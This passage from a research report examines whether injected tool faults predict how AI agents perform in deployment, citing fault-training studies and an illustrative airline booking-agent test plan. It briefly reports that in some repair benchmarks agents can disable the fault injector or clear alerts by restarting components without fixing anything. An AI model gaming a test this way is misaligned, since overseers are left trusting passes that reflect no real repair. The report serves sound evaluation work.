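Only 57% of the runs that succeeded in text also succeeded in Habitat. Failure in text predicted the Habitat result more reliably, since only 11% of those runs succeeded there. The text version was useful for choosing a method, because it ranked the four methods in the same order as Habitat, but it greatly overstated how often the chosen method would work. Tasks that were easier in text also tended to be easier in Habitat (a rank correlation of 0.61).

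These text runs appear to have contained no injected faults, so the comparison doesn't test whether the fault list was realistic. The paper's other results allow a rough check. The table shows how many percentage points each method's success rate fell when the testers injected faults in text, and how many it fell when testing moved from fault-free text to Habitat.

| Method | Lost to injected faults | Lost in Habitat |
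| --- | --- | --- |
| BT-Agent | 2.3 | 24.8 |
| ReAct | 3.9 | 27.4 |
| Act | 9.0 | 19.7 |
| CaP-X (adapted) | 7.9 | 17.9 |

The columns come from different sets of tasks (161 and 39) with different limits on each run, so small differences between them are not meaningful. But problems that arose in the Habitat simulator without being injected reduced every method's success at least twice as much as the injected faults did. The injected faults also poorly predicted which method would lose the most successes. Act lost 21% of its successes to them and BT-Agent only 4%, yet both lost about 30% in Habitat.

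In one Habitat failure, two of the agent's perception tools gave conflicting results about whether a wallet was visible in the same image, and the agent repeatedly failed to photograph it. The list of injected faults includes a photograph that yields no evidence, but not conflicting results from two tools.

On the real robot, BT-Agent completed 11 of 15 trials (95% confidence interval about 48 to 89%) across five tasks that weren't used in Habitat. These trials show that the system can work outside a simulator, but not whether its simulated score predicted its real one. In separate tests on the robot, Hübel and colleagues injected timeouts while it was moving and simulated a low battery. The agent retried after the timeouts and completed all three of those trials, which are too few to compare with the results in text.

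### The same models on injected and real faults

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared an agent's score under injected tool faults with the same agent's failure rate in deployment. The closest evidence concerns agents that diagnose faults in other systems.

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, tested agents that look for the cause of a wrong result in a database. Most of their cases contain injected faults, but they also collected past incidents, each with a version of the system that reproduced the problem and a corrected version that didn't. They made two comparisons, each with three models:

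| Model | Correct cause, injected faults | Correct cause, real incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

The first three rows cover ten real incidents and injected faults from the same family of databases. The last three cover 40 real incidents but a broader set of injected faults, so the two kinds of fault are less closely matched.

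The models ranked in the same order on injected and real faults in both comparisons. With only three models, two rankings will agree by chance one time in six, so this is mildly encouraging at best. The scores, however, differed between injected and real faults. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 41% on injected faults but diagnosed only two of the 40 real incidents, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on real faults than on injected ones.

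The mix of faults probably explains much of this. In the first comparison, the injected faults and the real incidents shared no fault family. Nearly all the real incidents were query logic mistakes that produced no error message. The injected faults included renamed columns and missing values, which hardly any model could diagnose with adequate evidence, and this may have lowered the strongest model's score. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek did so badly on the real incidents.

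These incidents were real, but the test differed from deployment. Kwok and colleagues kept only problems they could reproduce, which excludes the elusive faults that are hardest to diagnose. They took the 40 incidents from a public benchmark, so some models may have seen them in training. An agent investigating somebody else's broken database is also in a different position from a booking agent whose own tool has just given it a false confirmation.

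Injected faults can also be easier to remove than real ones. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair cloud systems, criticises tests that inject only symptoms, such as dropped network packets. The system has no defect to repair, so the only way to end the problem is to stop the injector. In two other benchmarks, the agent can find the injector and switch it off. In one of these, repeatedly restarting components clears the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing anything.

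Other work on diagnosis doesn't fill the gap. One of the two datasets in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases with injected faults. The team injected each fault several times before accepting it, which favours faults that look much the same every time. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analyses 5,000 diagnosis attempts but leaves production incidents to future work.

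*DistDebug-Bench* (2026) starts from 120 real incidents in 11 distributed systems and finds that agents are much better at navigating the code than at locating the cause. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent in daily use that has worked on several thousand production incidents. The agent found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that received a score, and a useful direction in 60%. Only investigations whose outcome a human responder had reviewed received a score, so the success rate across all incidents is unknown.

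## Studies of training on injected faults

Varied practice helped pilots handle an emergency they had never faced, and several teams have tried similar training with AI agents. Their results also help show what a fault test can measure. If practice on one set of faults helps an agent with another set, the two probably require some common skill, and a score on one gives some information about the other. If the agent improves only on the faults it practised, a high score may show only that it has seen them before.

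How much a result proves depends on what was new in the test. Suppose the developers of the booking agent train it on timeouts and lost updates. They could then test four kinds of transfer:

- New tasks. The same faults occur while the agent handles requests it hasn't seen before.
- New tools. The same faults occur in a hotel system that the agent has never used.
- New fault types. The search tool returns last week's fares, which never happened in training.
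- Natural failures. The airline's own software goes wrong in daily use.

### Retry, switch or stop

Random faults can reward a lucky retry, and they can also punish a sensible choice if the next call happens to break. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, deal with this by deciding before each run what would solve the task:

- Retrying works. No tool is permanently out of action, so the agent can finish with the tools it started with.
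- Switching is required. One tool stays blocked for the whole run, but another gives the same information, such as a product search by name instead of by number.
- Nothing works. Every route to the answer stays blocked, and the agent should stop and hand the customer over to a human.

Calls to unblocked tools still have a 40% chance of a random fault, drawn from six explicit and three silent types. The injector never makes the same tool fail more than twice in a row, so a temporary fault can't become permanent by chance. The table shows how agents with fixed habits would perform.

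| Habit | Retrying works | Switching is required | Nothing works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep retrying | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Switch tools at the first error | Depends on the alternatives | Right | Wrong |
| Stop at the first error | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Retry twice, then switch, then stop | Right | Right | Right |

The scenarios expose an agent that only ever retries, which an ordinary random test may not. But an agent with the habit in the last row handles every scenario correctly without trying to work out what went wrong.

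The scenario in which nothing works appears only in training, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping. The paper doesn't report separate pass rates for the other two scenarios, so we can't see how often agents retried when they should have switched.

Before any training on injected faults, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks. Faults lowered performance in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The exception, a gain of three tasks out of 50, is probably noise, and so are some of the smallest losses. The result is not very surprising, because at these fault rates over 99% of runs with ten calls would include a fault. The paper describes the setting as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates.

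### New tasks and new tools

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 937 retail customer-service tasks with injected faults. During training, the prompt included notes on how often runs had recovered from each error, which tools could replace which, and when to retry or give up. They removed these notes for the main test of learning.

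| Test set | Untrained, no faults | Untrained, faults | Trained, faults | Gain in points | Share of the loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail (402 new tasks) | 64.3% | 20.1% | 26.4% | 6.3 | 14% |
| Airline (584 tasks) | 60.2% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 2.7 | 9% |
| Function calling (200 tasks) | 31.5% | 13.5% | 15.0% | 1.5 | 8% |

The retail row measures transfer to new tasks, and the other two rows measure transfer to new tools as well. The gain in points is less than half as large for airline tasks as for retail tasks, and a quarter as large for function calling. This is partly because the faults lowered the untrained model's scores less in those two rows, which left fewer points to recover. The last column gives the gain as a share of the points the untrained model lost to the faults, and this share falls less steeply.

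The retail gain looks real. It is an average over five evaluation runs that varied little, and the score without faults barely changed, so the model hadn't just become better at retail work. Training a second model, Qwen3-8B, raised its score by 4.1 points. The evidence for the other gains is much weaker. The function-calling gain amounts to three tasks, and the gain on a further test of telecom tasks was one task out of 114. Each model was also trained only once, and another training run might have given a different result.

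The notes helped more than the training did. They raised the untrained model's retail score with faults from 20.1% to 36.9%, and notes and training together raised it to 40.8%. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the notes, because the software updated them after each test task according to whether the run had succeeded. A deployed agent rarely gets such prompt and reliable feedback.

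Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) report results in *PALADIN* that look far stronger. They began with a public set of tool-use tasks and ToolScan, a taxonomy that sorts tool-use errors into seven classes, such as invented arguments and incomplete output. A program injected a chosen error at a chosen turn. GPT-5 then wrote a continuation in which the agent retried, corrected its call, switched tools or stopped with an explanation. This produced over 50,000 training examples, about a fifth of them without failures. When the trained agent meets an error while running, it also looks up the most similar one in a list of about 55 and follows the recovery action listed with it.

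Kraishan cites the rise in recovery from 24% to 90% for one model from Google's Gemma family. Across all four models, recovery rates rose from 22–50% to 80–96%. On unfamiliar tools, the agents kept 95.2% of their recovery performance.

These figures should be discounted somewhat. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries for training, simulated the tools in the test and graded the results against guidelines that listed the expected strategies. The score therefore partly measures how closely an agent follows GPT-5's advice. An agent without the training reached 76.3% with Gemma when a helper model chose from prepared recovery actions. When Vuddanti and colleagues removed the lookup from their own agent, its rate fell to 61.4%. The test with unfamiliar tools used the same simulator and error taxonomy.

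Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, have a better control, because they compare training with and without injected noise. The noise included errors, truncated replies and misleading content from tools, as well as vague or inconsistent users. They trained in synthetic environments and tested on *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with similar categories of noise and some of the same authors. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training with noise rather than without it raised scores by 4.6 points on noisy retail tasks and 5.5 on noisy airline tasks. It also raised scores by 1.1 and 2.5 points when the tasks had no noise. The differences, 3.5 points for retail and 3.0 for airline, seem specific to coping with noise.

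More faults in training aren't always better, since a model that almost never succeeds gets few rewards to learn from. When Chen, Cai and colleagues put noise into every training run instead of at most half, the score on noisy delivery tasks fell from 21.5% to 13.3%, lower than the 16.0% from training without noise. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that occasional "not available" errors in training did little harm, but when they occurred in 10% of calls, the agent became worse at tasks without faults.

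At least one developer, the Chinese company Meituan, already trains this way. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with noisy instructions and tools, and reports large gains under noise with no loss on clean tasks. Meituan researchers also worked on the experiments by Chen, Cai and colleagues, so the report isn't independent confirmation of those results.

### New fault types

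Vuddanti and colleagues also injected errors that were not on their list of 55, and report recovery above 79% for all four models. However, the quoted rates match those from their main test to a tenth of a point. They may just be the main results repeated, in which case we don't know how the agents did on new errors. The unlisted errors could also belong to the seven classes the agents had practised.

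Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *AgentRobustBench*, a benchmark earlier called RobustBench-TC. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 16 kinds of problem in the text an agent reads before it acts, such as typing errors, two tools with the same name and misleading tool descriptions. They deliberately left out failures in the tools' responses. They then tested the model on tasks where its first tool call returned one of six such failures, including timeouts, refused authorisation and malformed data.

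| The same model | Correct without errors | Correct after a failed call | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Trained on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Trained on altered text | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

Zhou and colleagues compare the last two rows and conclude that training on altered text closed about 27% of the gap, although the model had never been trained on a failed call. This is less impressive given the first row, which shows that the model's drop was already 23.7 points before any tool training. Training on clean examples therefore seems to have made the model more fragile, and training on altered text mostly avoided that damage. Perhaps a model trained only on working tools learns to act as if tools always work.

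They attribute the improvement to persistence. Across 1,194 runs with a failed call, the model trained on altered text gave up without another call about 240 times, compared with 380 for the model trained on clean examples. The 140 fewer abandoned runs correspond to 106 more successes and 34 more wrong calls.

But the test could reward only persistence. A second call to the correct tool always earned full credit and giving up always earned none, even after authorisation was refused, when retrying rarely helps in deployment.

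A second experiment avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues trained the model on typing errors, rewording and duplicate tools, then tested it on misleading tool descriptions, which retrying doesn't fix. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training on only the other faults produced 4.2 points of improvement, a bit over a third of the 11.5 points gained when misleading descriptions were included. This is probably the best estimate so far of transfer between fault types, though it comes from one small model and doesn't involve broken tools.

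### Natural failures

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained agents on injected faults and then measured how they handle natural failures in deployment. Some related studies involve learning from natural failures instead of injected ones.

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) used an agent's own mistakes. Their program, also called Sentry, monitors an agent for invalid actions, loops and reasoning that doesn't fit what the agent has seen. When it detects a problem, it suggests a repair, and if the agent recovers, it saves a short lesson in a playbook. The agent learns through these notes rather than through training, since the model's weights never change.

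Ji and colleagues built a playbook on 50 tasks, froze it and tested it on 50 others. Compared with the same program without a playbook, it raised the average reward on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 0.251 to 0.364, and completion on a set of recorded web tasks from 53.3% to 65.1%. Showing the agent the whole playbook all the time lowered the scores to 0.296 and 59.9%, much as a standing instruction to doubt search results lowered accuracy when the tools worked.

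They also split runs into two copies at 200 points where Sentry was about to suggest a repair. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the copies with the suggestion and 33.5% of those without it. Sentry's own model judged these recoveries, although human annotators agreed with about 82% of its judgements. Final scores, which don't depend on that model, were better with the suggestion in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and equal in 101.

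Natural mistakes are therefore regular enough for lessons from one task to help with another. But the agent learned these lessons from its own errors, in the same environments as the test. For example, a booking agent that has learned to stop repeating a useless search may not know what to do when the payment system goes down.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, changed the model's weights, again using its own mistakes. When the model makes a bad tool call in training, a second model writes a realistic error message, and the first model practises recovering from that point. They argue that a fixed collection of errors becomes outdated because a model makes different mistakes as it improves. Their method raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points on one benchmark and brought gains on two others with quite different tools.

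*Agent-Reflex* (2026) trains agents on faults drawn from recorded errors rather than invented ones. Its developers logged 177,700 tool replies while agents worked on nine public benchmarks, sorted the 24,510 errors among them into eight families, and injected errors from those families at random during training. The injected errors should therefore resemble those of real software, but their timing is artificial, and the log omits silent faults, which produce no error message.

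| Result | New in the test | Unchanged from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, retail | Tasks | Tools, fault types, injector settings |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, airline and function calling | Tasks, tools | Fault types, injector settings |
| Chen, Cai and colleagues | Tasks, tools | Broad categories of fault |
| Vuddanti and colleagues, unfamiliar tools | Tools | Simulator, error taxonomy |
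| Vuddanti and colleagues, unlisted errors | Tasks, individual errors | Simulator, probably error classes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tasks, fault types | Short tasks with a single request |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Tasks, tools | Reliance on the model's own mistakes |
| Ji and colleagues | Tasks | Environments, kinds of natural mistake |

### Learning the injector's habits

A trained agent may have learned how the injector behaves instead of how to handle faults. In Bench2Robust, the injector used the same nine fault types in training and testing. A third attempt at an unblocked tool always worked. An explicit fault stopped the call before it changed anything, so a retry could never repeat an action. Under these rules, retrying twice is nearly always safe and usually enough.

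Outside the simulator, that habit could charge a customer twice when a payment's confirmation gets lost. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't simulate this case. Their injector also draws authorisation errors anew for each call, so a retry often succeeds, whereas an expired password would keep failing. With the notes in place, training added 10.2 points on tasks with authorisation errors, and some of that gain could disappear in deployment.

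Vuddanti and colleagues found direct evidence that agents pick up such habits. When they trained agents on injected failures without the recoveries written by GPT-5, the agents overfitted to a "retry-once" rule and missed chances to change their plan or switch tools. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, but the behaviour is what the rival explanation predicts.

Other results suggest that agents learn more than to retry. When tested under noise, the agent that Chen, Cai and colleagues trained with noise made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 for the one trained without it, so it wasn't succeeding by retrying more. Retrying can't explain the gain on misleading descriptions either.

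Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also varied the injector's limits at test time. With at most one, two or three failures in a row, their full system beat the untrained model by 28.3, 22.2 and 19.9 points, so its advantage shrank as retries became less dependable. The limit on total faults rose along with the limit on consecutive failures, and the full system included the notes, so this test can't separate the effect of training from these other factors.

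A more decisive experiment would reverse the injector's habits between training and testing. A developer could train two copies of the booking agent on the same tasks with identical error messages. For one copy, faults would clear on a retry. For the other, they would last, and a second tool would offer a way round. The developer would then test both copies under both rules. These invented results would point to learned habits:

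| | Test: retrying works | Test: switching is required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained where retrying worked | 80% | 30% |
| Trained where switching was required | 35% | 80% |

If both copies instead beat an untrained agent in both columns, they would have learned something more general. The error messages have to be identical; otherwise an agent could learn that one wording means "retry" and another means "switch".

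Even this wouldn't catch an agent that always retries twice, then switches, then stops. To catch it, the test needs a fault that makes retrying harmful, such as one where the injector lets a payment through but drops the confirmation. Some runs should also make the task impossible to finish and give the agent credit for stopping and telling the customer.

Part of this is possible with existing tools. RetryRealistic, the testbed by Kaynar and colleagues, combines temporary and permanent faults with alternative routes. Running the agents from Bench2Robust on it before and after training would show whether the gains from training hold with a different fault injector.

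## Designing a fault test whose results carry over to deployment

An airline deciding whether to deploy the booking agent needs to know how often faults will make it fail with real customers. The airline can't get that rate from a benchmark score, because the benchmark's faults may be much rarer or more common in its own systems. A better plan is to start with the failure rate in deployment and work out which runs are needed to estimate it. All numbers for the booking agent are illustrative.

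### The quantity to estimate

Suppose the agent fails if a customer ends up with the wrong booking, a wrong charge or false information. The deployment risk R is the share of tasks in which a fault occurs and the agent then fails:

R = Σ f(i, m) × p(i, m)

Here f(i, m) is the share of tasks in which fault i occurs at moment m, and p(i, m) is the share of those tasks in which the agent fails. The sum covers every type of fault and every moment. It assumes at most one fault per task, so combinations of faults would need their own terms. It also leaves out failures on tasks without a fault; matched clean runs measure those.

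| Fault | Tasks affected | Agent then fails | Contribution to risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost update | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Payment timeout | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Stale fare | 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Total | | | 0.7% |

Suppose that faults missing from this list affect another 0.5% of tasks. The agent might handle all of them or none, so the true risk is between 0.7% and 1.2%. Repeating the three listed faults makes their measured failure rates more precise, but no number of repeats would narrow that range, because none would include an unlisted fault.

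When a fault occurs matters as much as its type. Suppose three-quarters of payment timeouts happen before the charge goes through and the rest happen after. If the agent fails on 20% of the early timeouts and all of the late ones, its average failure rate is 40%, as in the table. A script that stops the payment only before the charge would give a failure rate of 20% and a total risk of 0.5% instead of 0.7%.

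The airline can estimate how often each fault occurs before it deploys the agent, because its website and staff already use the same booking system. Error logs record timeouts, and comparing confirmations with the database reveals lost updates. If 50 of 10,000 past tasks involved a stale fare, the 95% interval for that fault's frequency is about 0.4 to 0.7%. The agent may call the tools more often than people do, so these counts are only a starting point. Any error in the counts also makes the result wrong. If payment timeouts actually affect 2% of tasks, for example, the total for the listed faults is 1.1%.

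### What a run without failures proves

If the agent handles a lost update correctly in 60 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be several percent. With a failure rate of p, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 4.9%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n runs without a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests controllers trained by trial and error, uses the exact formula at 90% confidence, where a 5% bound requires about 45 runs without a failure.

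The bound for 60 runs holds only if the runs are independent. If a tester repeats six bookings ten times each and the agent does the same thing on every repeat, the evidence is closer to six runs, and the bound rises to 39%. Using 60 different bookings is better.

Scripting the fault saves a great deal of work. Lost updates affect 2% of tasks, so if the agent fails at most 5% of the tasks with a lost update, lost updates cause failures in at most 0.1% of all tasks. Establishing the same limit without scripting would require observing about 3,000 ordinary tasks with no failure from this cause, though the saving depends on the 2% figure being right.

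When some runs fail, the result may not show whether the agent is good enough. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore allows a verdict of inconclusive as well as pass and fail. Suppose the airline requires 85% success on a fault and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, or 90%. The verdict is inconclusive because the 95% interval, about 79 to 96%, includes 85%.

### Hitting the dangerous moment

Suppose a booking takes 20 steps and a fault does harm at only two of them, steps 14 and 15, around the payment. A fault injected at a random step has a 10% chance of hitting one of these two, so the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of hitting one at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). A fault at a fixed step hits one of them in every run or in none. If the tester chose step 5, the agent would get an excellent score over a thousand runs without being tested at either step where a fault does harm.

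If the agent fails only some of the time, a test may have to hit the window more than once to see a failure. With a 40% failure rate inside the window, random placement needs 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A sweep that injects the fault at each step in turn hits the window twice in 20 runs, provided that a given step number falls at the same point in the task in every run. It often doesn't, which is a reason to trigger the fault on an event instead of a step number.

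Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SequenceFI*, measured the difference this makes in four demonstration applications built from many small services. They defined nine timing-dependent faults, such as losing a payment's confirmation after the charge, and ran 50 trials of each with every method:

| What sets off the fault | Hit the intended moment exactly once |
| --- | --- |
| A request to the chosen service | 0% |
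| The chosen service's request or response, as specified | 55.6% |
| The same, but only after specified earlier events | 100% |

Unguided random search took an average of 726 attempts to find a suitable set of earlier events, and a search guided by recorded runs took 23. Tan and colleagues' method, which works out the events from the recordings, took one. Agents are less regular than the applications tested, so a trigger built from one run may not fit the next.

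For actions that change something, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends interrupting the program at five fixed points. Applied to the booking agent's payment, they are:

| Moment of the crash | Has the customer paid? | Right response after a restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agent sends the request | No | Send the request |
| After sending, before the charge | No, but the agent can't tell | Check, then charge |
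| After the charge, before the confirmation arrives | Yes, but the agent can't tell | Check, and don't charge again |
| After the confirmation, before the program saves it | Yes, but the record is gone | Check, and save the result |
| After the program saves it | Yes | Move on to the next step |

Jarmak says that randomly placed crashes don't replace this sweep. That seems right for payments, where the dangerous moments are known, but less convincing for a long conversation, where nobody may know which step matters.

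### A combined plan

The airline needs several kinds of test because each one covers something that the others miss. It first does three clean runs of each of 60 different bookings, and then uses:

| Kind of test | Illustrative size | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted faults | 60 bookings × 7 faults = 420 runs | Finding causes and checking new versions |
| Random faults with recorded seeds | 500 runs | Timings and combinations nobody planned |
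| Hidden faults | 12 families × 15 bookings = 180 runs | Faults the developers didn't prepare for |
| Live trial with limited permissions | 1,500 tasks | Faults missing from every list |

**Scripted faults.** The seven faults are the five payment crashes, a lost update and a stale fare. Before running them, the tester writes down what the agent should do. For a payment crash, the agent might have to finish the booking within two minutes, charge the customer once and state the correct total. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also calls for documented criteria in its guidance *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, and says that an experiment without them is just "an interesting demo". The criteria should cover which fallback should start, how much the service may degrade and how long recovery may take.

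The tester also has to show that the test works. Jarmak suggests including a naive program that restarts from the beginning after every crash. It should charge the customer twice whenever the crash comes after the charge. If it doesn't, the crash probably happened at the wrong moment, or the test software prevented the second charge. The test software also mustn't give the agent any information that the real system wouldn't, such as whether the payment went through.

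A log entry that a fault was scheduled doesn't prove that it happened. The records of Xu's original trials with lost or delayed replies didn't show which of the two had occurred, so Xu ran more trials with direct evidence of each. For every run of the booking agent, the log should show whether the fault fired and whether the agent saw contradicting evidence before it used the false information. The tester should take the final state from the airline's and the bank's records, not from the agent's own report.

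Random fault injection can miss rare combinations of faults. One that occurs in 0.1% of runs has only a 39% chance of appearing in 500 runs. Some of the random runs should contain several faults in a row, because recovering once doesn't show that the agent will recover again.

Jarmak bases that advice on *A Comprehensive Benchmarking Analysis of Fault Recovery in Stream Processing Frameworks* (2024), in which Vogel, Henning and colleagues tested three programs that process continuous streams of data. They shut down randomly chosen workers every five minutes. One program, Kafka Streams, handled the sixth failure fairly well but took about four minutes to recover from the seventh. When they shut down four workers at once, it did not fully recover within five minutes after four of the ten failures. Although the failures were evenly spaced, they occurred when the program was in different states.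 Jarmak points out that a test that stopped after one successful restart would have missed these differences in recovery.

Jarmak rates this study as the only strong one behind the book's chapter on recovery testing, and it concerns data software rather than agents. Most of the other evidence comes from databases and cloud systems. Jarmak's own demonstration passed all 13 checks, but it tested only one crash at one point, and the planned comparison of several systems never took place. The protocol is sensible engineering, but nobody has shown that it predicts how an agent will perform in deployment.

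An independent team writes the hidden faults and keeps them secret, as the SAIL-ON evaluators did. The team should write several families of faults, because twelve variants of a timeout would reveal little about how an agent handles other faults. One family might consist of tools that return conflicting results, and another of rules that change during a conversation.

Test designers can take ideas from AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, which sorts failures into broken components, breakdowns in coordination between agents, and disruptions to the business process. It says that testers most often miss the last of these. For example, a manager's approval might arrive a day late, or a partner airline might reject a ticket after the agent has confirmed it. Tests that only break tools would miss these cases because every tool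 still works.

A language model could help the team think of faults. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which tested this on cloud software, found that a model can produce faults that nobody had to anticipate. But the model may change several things at once, and its faults may not be realistic or repeatable, so someone has to check each fault and save the exact version used.

The number of fault families limits what the hidden test can show. If the agent handles all 12, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar families it would fail on is still 22%, and more runs per family would not lower it. This bound also assumes that the 12 families are a random sample of the faults the agent will meet, which they are not, because a team thought them up.

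In the live trial, the agent handles real requests. At first it only drafts changes for an employee to approve. Later it makes changes that the airline can reverse for free, and after that it takes small payments. Nobody injects faults. Reviewers look for failures whose cause isn't on any list.

By the rule of three, 1,500 tasks without such a failure would put the risk from unlisted faults below 0.2%, narrowing the total range from 0.7–1.2% to 0.7–0.9%. That bound covers only actions the agent had permission to take. If the agent couldn't take payments, these tasks provide no evidence about whether it would charge a customer twice, so the evidence about payments has to come from simulation until the airline lets it take them.

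The rule of three also assumes that the airline fixed the number of tasks in advance. If the airline checks the figures every day and stops as soon as they look good, its estimate will be too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks the results, but the test tasks must come from the same mix as in deployment, or from one that differs from it in a known way.

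In a set of about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, showing that this chance was below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. The chance had started at around 15%, and many kinds of failure were rare. An airline aiming for 0.2% would therefore probably need far more than 1,500 tasks if its agent keeps failing in new ways.

### From a natural failure to a scripted test

Suppose that during the live trial, a customer changes a flight while an airline employee is editing the same reservation. The update tool confirms the change, the employee's version overwrites it, and the agent tells the customer that everything is fine. The airline can turn this into a scripted test:

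1. Save the tool calls, the replies, their order and timing, and the state of the reservation before and after.
2. Recreate the failure in a copy of the system, then remove one condition at a time to find out which ones it needs.
3. Build a trigger from those conditions, such as a second edit that arrives between the agent's update and its next read.
4. Check that the old agent fails the test and the corrected one passes.
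5. Repeat the test with other bookings and other tools, to see whether the correction works beyond the original case.

Replaying the customer's messages may not reproduce the failure, because the model may choose different words or tool calls on the second run. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports, therefore advises developers to preserve or imitate the model behaviour that triggered the bug, such as the exact inputs it gave to a tool.

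*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents software that records every model call and tool call in a run, then replays some from the recording while running others with new code. In one of the paper's six incidents, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's mistaken order and checks whether the corrected trading tool blocks it. In all six incidents, the test failed the faulty code and passed the corrected code.

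Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see which ones the tests would catch. The tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. But no test built from these recordings could catch 110 of the changes, because each recording contains only one input. A replayed model call also can't show what a new model would do, so if the airline changes the model, it has to run the new one many times from the point just before the mistake.

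AWS recommends treating every production incident as an opportunity for a new regression test, and blocking a release if the agent has got worse at handling known failures. But once developers have seen a test, or it has entered a model's training data, it no longer measures how the agent handles unexpected faults. A hidden fault should therefore move to the scripted list as soon as the developers see it, and the independent team should write a replacement.

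### Checking the forecast against deployment

The airline should write down its forecast before release and compare it with what happens. The comparison needs enough tasks to distinguish between the possible failure rates. Seven failures in 1,000 tasks give a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.4%, which includes the whole range of 0.7% to 1.2%. Seventy in 10,000 give 0.55% to 0.88%, which rules out the upper end.

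OpenAI has tried such forecasts on its chat models, though not for tool faults. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. Across 60 comparisons, these rates correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five.

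The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no better than assuming that rates hadn't changed since the previous model, although they did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, including tools whose state the test couldn't reproduce. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

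The booking agent depends on such tools at almost every step, so the airline should check its simulator the same way. When a known fault occurs in deployment, the airline can recreate that task in the simulator and see whether the agent fails about as often as it does in deployment. If it fails in 40% of real payment timeouts but 10% of simulated ones, the simulator is wrong. If the two rates match but the total risk is higher than forecast, the faults are more common than the airline thought or its list of faults is incomplete.

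### What a report should disclose

A headline such as "0% failures" means little by itself. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without a denominator or a rounding rule, a reported 0% may not even mean zero failures. The rate also depends on whether it counts single runs or sets of runs. In one Gemini report discussed in the paper, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Under a similar rule for failures, an agent that fails in 5% of single runs would be counted as failing in about 40% of ten-run sets.

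A report on the booking agent should therefore give:

- the fault list, the source of each frequency, and the known omissions
- the trigger, duration and severity of each fault, with the seeds for random ones
- how often each fault was planned, how often it fired, and what happened to runs where it didn't
- what the developers knew beforehand, and any warning in the agent's prompt
- the number of different tasks and of repeats, with failure counts and intervals for faulty and clean runs
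- the definitions of failure and recovery, who or what judged them, and the number of runs with an unknown outcome
- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and test software, and the rules for retries and timeouts
- the agent's permissions in the live trial.

Jarmak also recommends publishing the event logs, with private data removed, and keeping correctness, reliability, speed and cost separate. A combined score would hide the difference between an agent that never charges twice but takes ten minutes to recover and one that recovers in seconds but occasionally charges twice. The results apply only to the setup that produced them, so a new model or a changed timeout requires new runs.

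### Cost, comparability and safety

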